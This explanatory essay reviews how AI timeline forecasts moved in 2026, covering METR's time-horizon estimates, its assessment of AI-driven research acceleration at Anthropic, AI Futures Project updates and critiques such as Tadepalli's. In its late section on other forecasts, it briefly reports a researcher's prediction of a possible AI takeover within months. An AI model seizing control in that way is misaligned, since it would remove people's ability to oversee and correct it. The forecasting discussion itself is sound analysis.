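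New evidence soon suggested that AI was improving faster than expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record holder. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

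The AI Futures team reacted to the same trend. The table shows their median dates for the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the April change, including new measurements and a shorter estimate of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, this lower requirement accounts for about six months of his shift, or roughly a third. The team's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

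In August the team added a simpler method that avoids the finishing-line problem. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 that month, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

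The present uplift is hard to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic employees that averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027, so even this large difference in present uplift changes the date by only 20 months. The assumption of steady exponential growth matters more, because a slowdown would delay all of these dates.

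The team also checked events against *AI 2027* itself. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after its publication. At the slower pace, that step would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimated pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's.

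### METR's findings at Anthropic

The largest change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says the researchers reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and spoke to about 15 people. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

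According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

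The "twice as fast" estimate is not robust. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also depends on the index's scale, since nobody knows whether a ten-point gain near the top is as large an improvement as one lower down. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest kind to train a model on.

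Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers have some reason to trust METR on this. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

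In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Why a doubling implies much faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers about tenfold. She starts from the fact that AI improves through both better algorithms and more training computation. She did not work on the METR investigation.

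Suppose training computation and algorithmic progress each used to multiply a model's effective computation by three every year, for a total of nine. At twice that pace, effective computation would grow by a factor of 9², or 81, each year. If training computation still supplies only a factor of three, algorithms must supply the other 27, or 3³, which is three times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

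Researchers also need chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental chips matter equally, so

research output = √(labour × chips).

To triple output with the same chips, labour must rise ninefold. She then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which she says fits her estimate surprisingly well. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she does not present this as her forecast.

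### The November update

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures team published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

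All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They also say TED-AI could automate all white-collar work. That sounds like a different milestone, since automating office work may require trust, legal permission or access to records as well as ability.

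The team reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all four methods depend on data from Anthropic, and the first and last both use METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The last method also keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% had reached that level by then. It therefore relies on the model's most extreme cases just after the model made a bad prediction. The team acknowledges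 that the model was wrong and says it has reached no strong conclusion about why. It published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the calculations might contain errors.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he explains why he came to doubt the conclusions people drew from them.

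He argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which might not carry over to other fields. An AI researcher can run an experiment on a computer and see the score within hours, but someone learning to manage a hospital or negotiate a treaty gets feedback slowly, and much of the relevant information isn't written down. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often think that collecting data in fields like these will be the bottleneck, and METR's report contains no evidence against that view. This is his strongest objection, because it applies even if every number in the report is right, and because the AI Futures team calls this part of its own model very rough. However, it doesn't show that the bottleneck exists, since a superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from much less data.

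Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic used more chips for experiments. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but not experimental computation. A company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. In Cotra's formula, tripling research output takes nine times the labour if the number of chips stays the same, but only three times if the chips triple too. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which doubling experimental computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

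Third, he questions the 12-fold speed-up that employees reported in informal polls on Slack. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its staff, or 30% of its computation, to keep the latest models. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

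OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. The answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If the effects multiply, 1.24 from extra chips and 1.12 from AI's help give 1.39. That is far below METR's central estimate of 2 but almost exactly the 1.4 METR found when it included other companies' models. His account is therefore consistent with one reading of METR's data, though not the one METR preferred.

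Another reason for Tadepalli's doubt is that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with its rivals' during 2026. If better internal models were the key to progress, the company should have fallen further behind, because its internal models were weaker. He concedes that it may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

### Other dates in late 2026

METR's report changed other people's forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI would take off slowly, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. He also called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These two estimates concern different events, a takeover and the arrival of superintelligence, and either could happen without the other.

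Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He uses "superintelligence" for both that milestone and TED-AI, while Tadepalli uses it only for TED-AI. Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, both milestones come before ASI. A headline about "superintelligence in 2027" can therefore refer to any of the three systems, and the superhuman AI researcher might do nothing well except AI research.

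Forecasting platforms gave later dates even for AGI, which is easier to achieve than superintelligence, but these forecasts came before METR's report. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In April 2026 the median forecast for the harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions was 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel repeatedly polls experts, superforecasters and the public, mostly about nearer events such as benchmark scores. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024. It asked when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

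### Who was too slow and who was too fast

That 28-year gap is the largest in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts. These include forecasts by Benjamin Todd himself, a writer on AI, who made them partly as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
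| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

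Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, as superforecasters also had in the 2022 tournament. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

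Todd traces part of his error to how he read test scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was better understood as a doubling. A score that starts at 2% and gains two points every six months reaches 10% after two years, while one that doubles every six months reaches 32%. He had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, but it didn't.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The record therefore supports earlier dates for benchmark scores much better than for social upheaval. It is too early to judge the boldest company prediction, Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, because that deadline is still a few months away. Redwood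 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets "powerful AI" as AI that can do virtually all AI research and most remote scientific work.

### How the 2026 shift compares with 2022–23

The 2026 shift was smaller in years than the one between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, but larger as a share of the time remaining. Between August and November 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about the end of 2028 to some time in 2027. His expected wait fell from about 28 months to at most 14, though only three months had passed. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by 13 years, which cut the surveyed researchers' expected wait by about a third.

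The evidence also differed from that of 2022 and 2023, when researchers saw what new models could do and anyone could test ChatGPT. In November 2026 forecasters reacted mainly to an estimate of how fast one company was working, and most of the best evidence for that estimate was secret. Those who changed their forecasts were a small group who already followed the subject closely, whereas the earlier change appeared in a survey of thousands of people.

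In both cases, some of the change in forecasts came from people catching up with earlier evidence. Metaculus forecasters had reacted to new language models in spring 2022, well before most researchers did. Mowshowitz complains that people were similarly late to react in November 2026, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of its own speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

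Forecasts that rest so heavily on one measurement could return to later dates just as quickly. For example, if Anthropic disclosed that it had greatly increased its experimental computation over the past year, much of the case for 2027 would weaken without any change in what its models can do.
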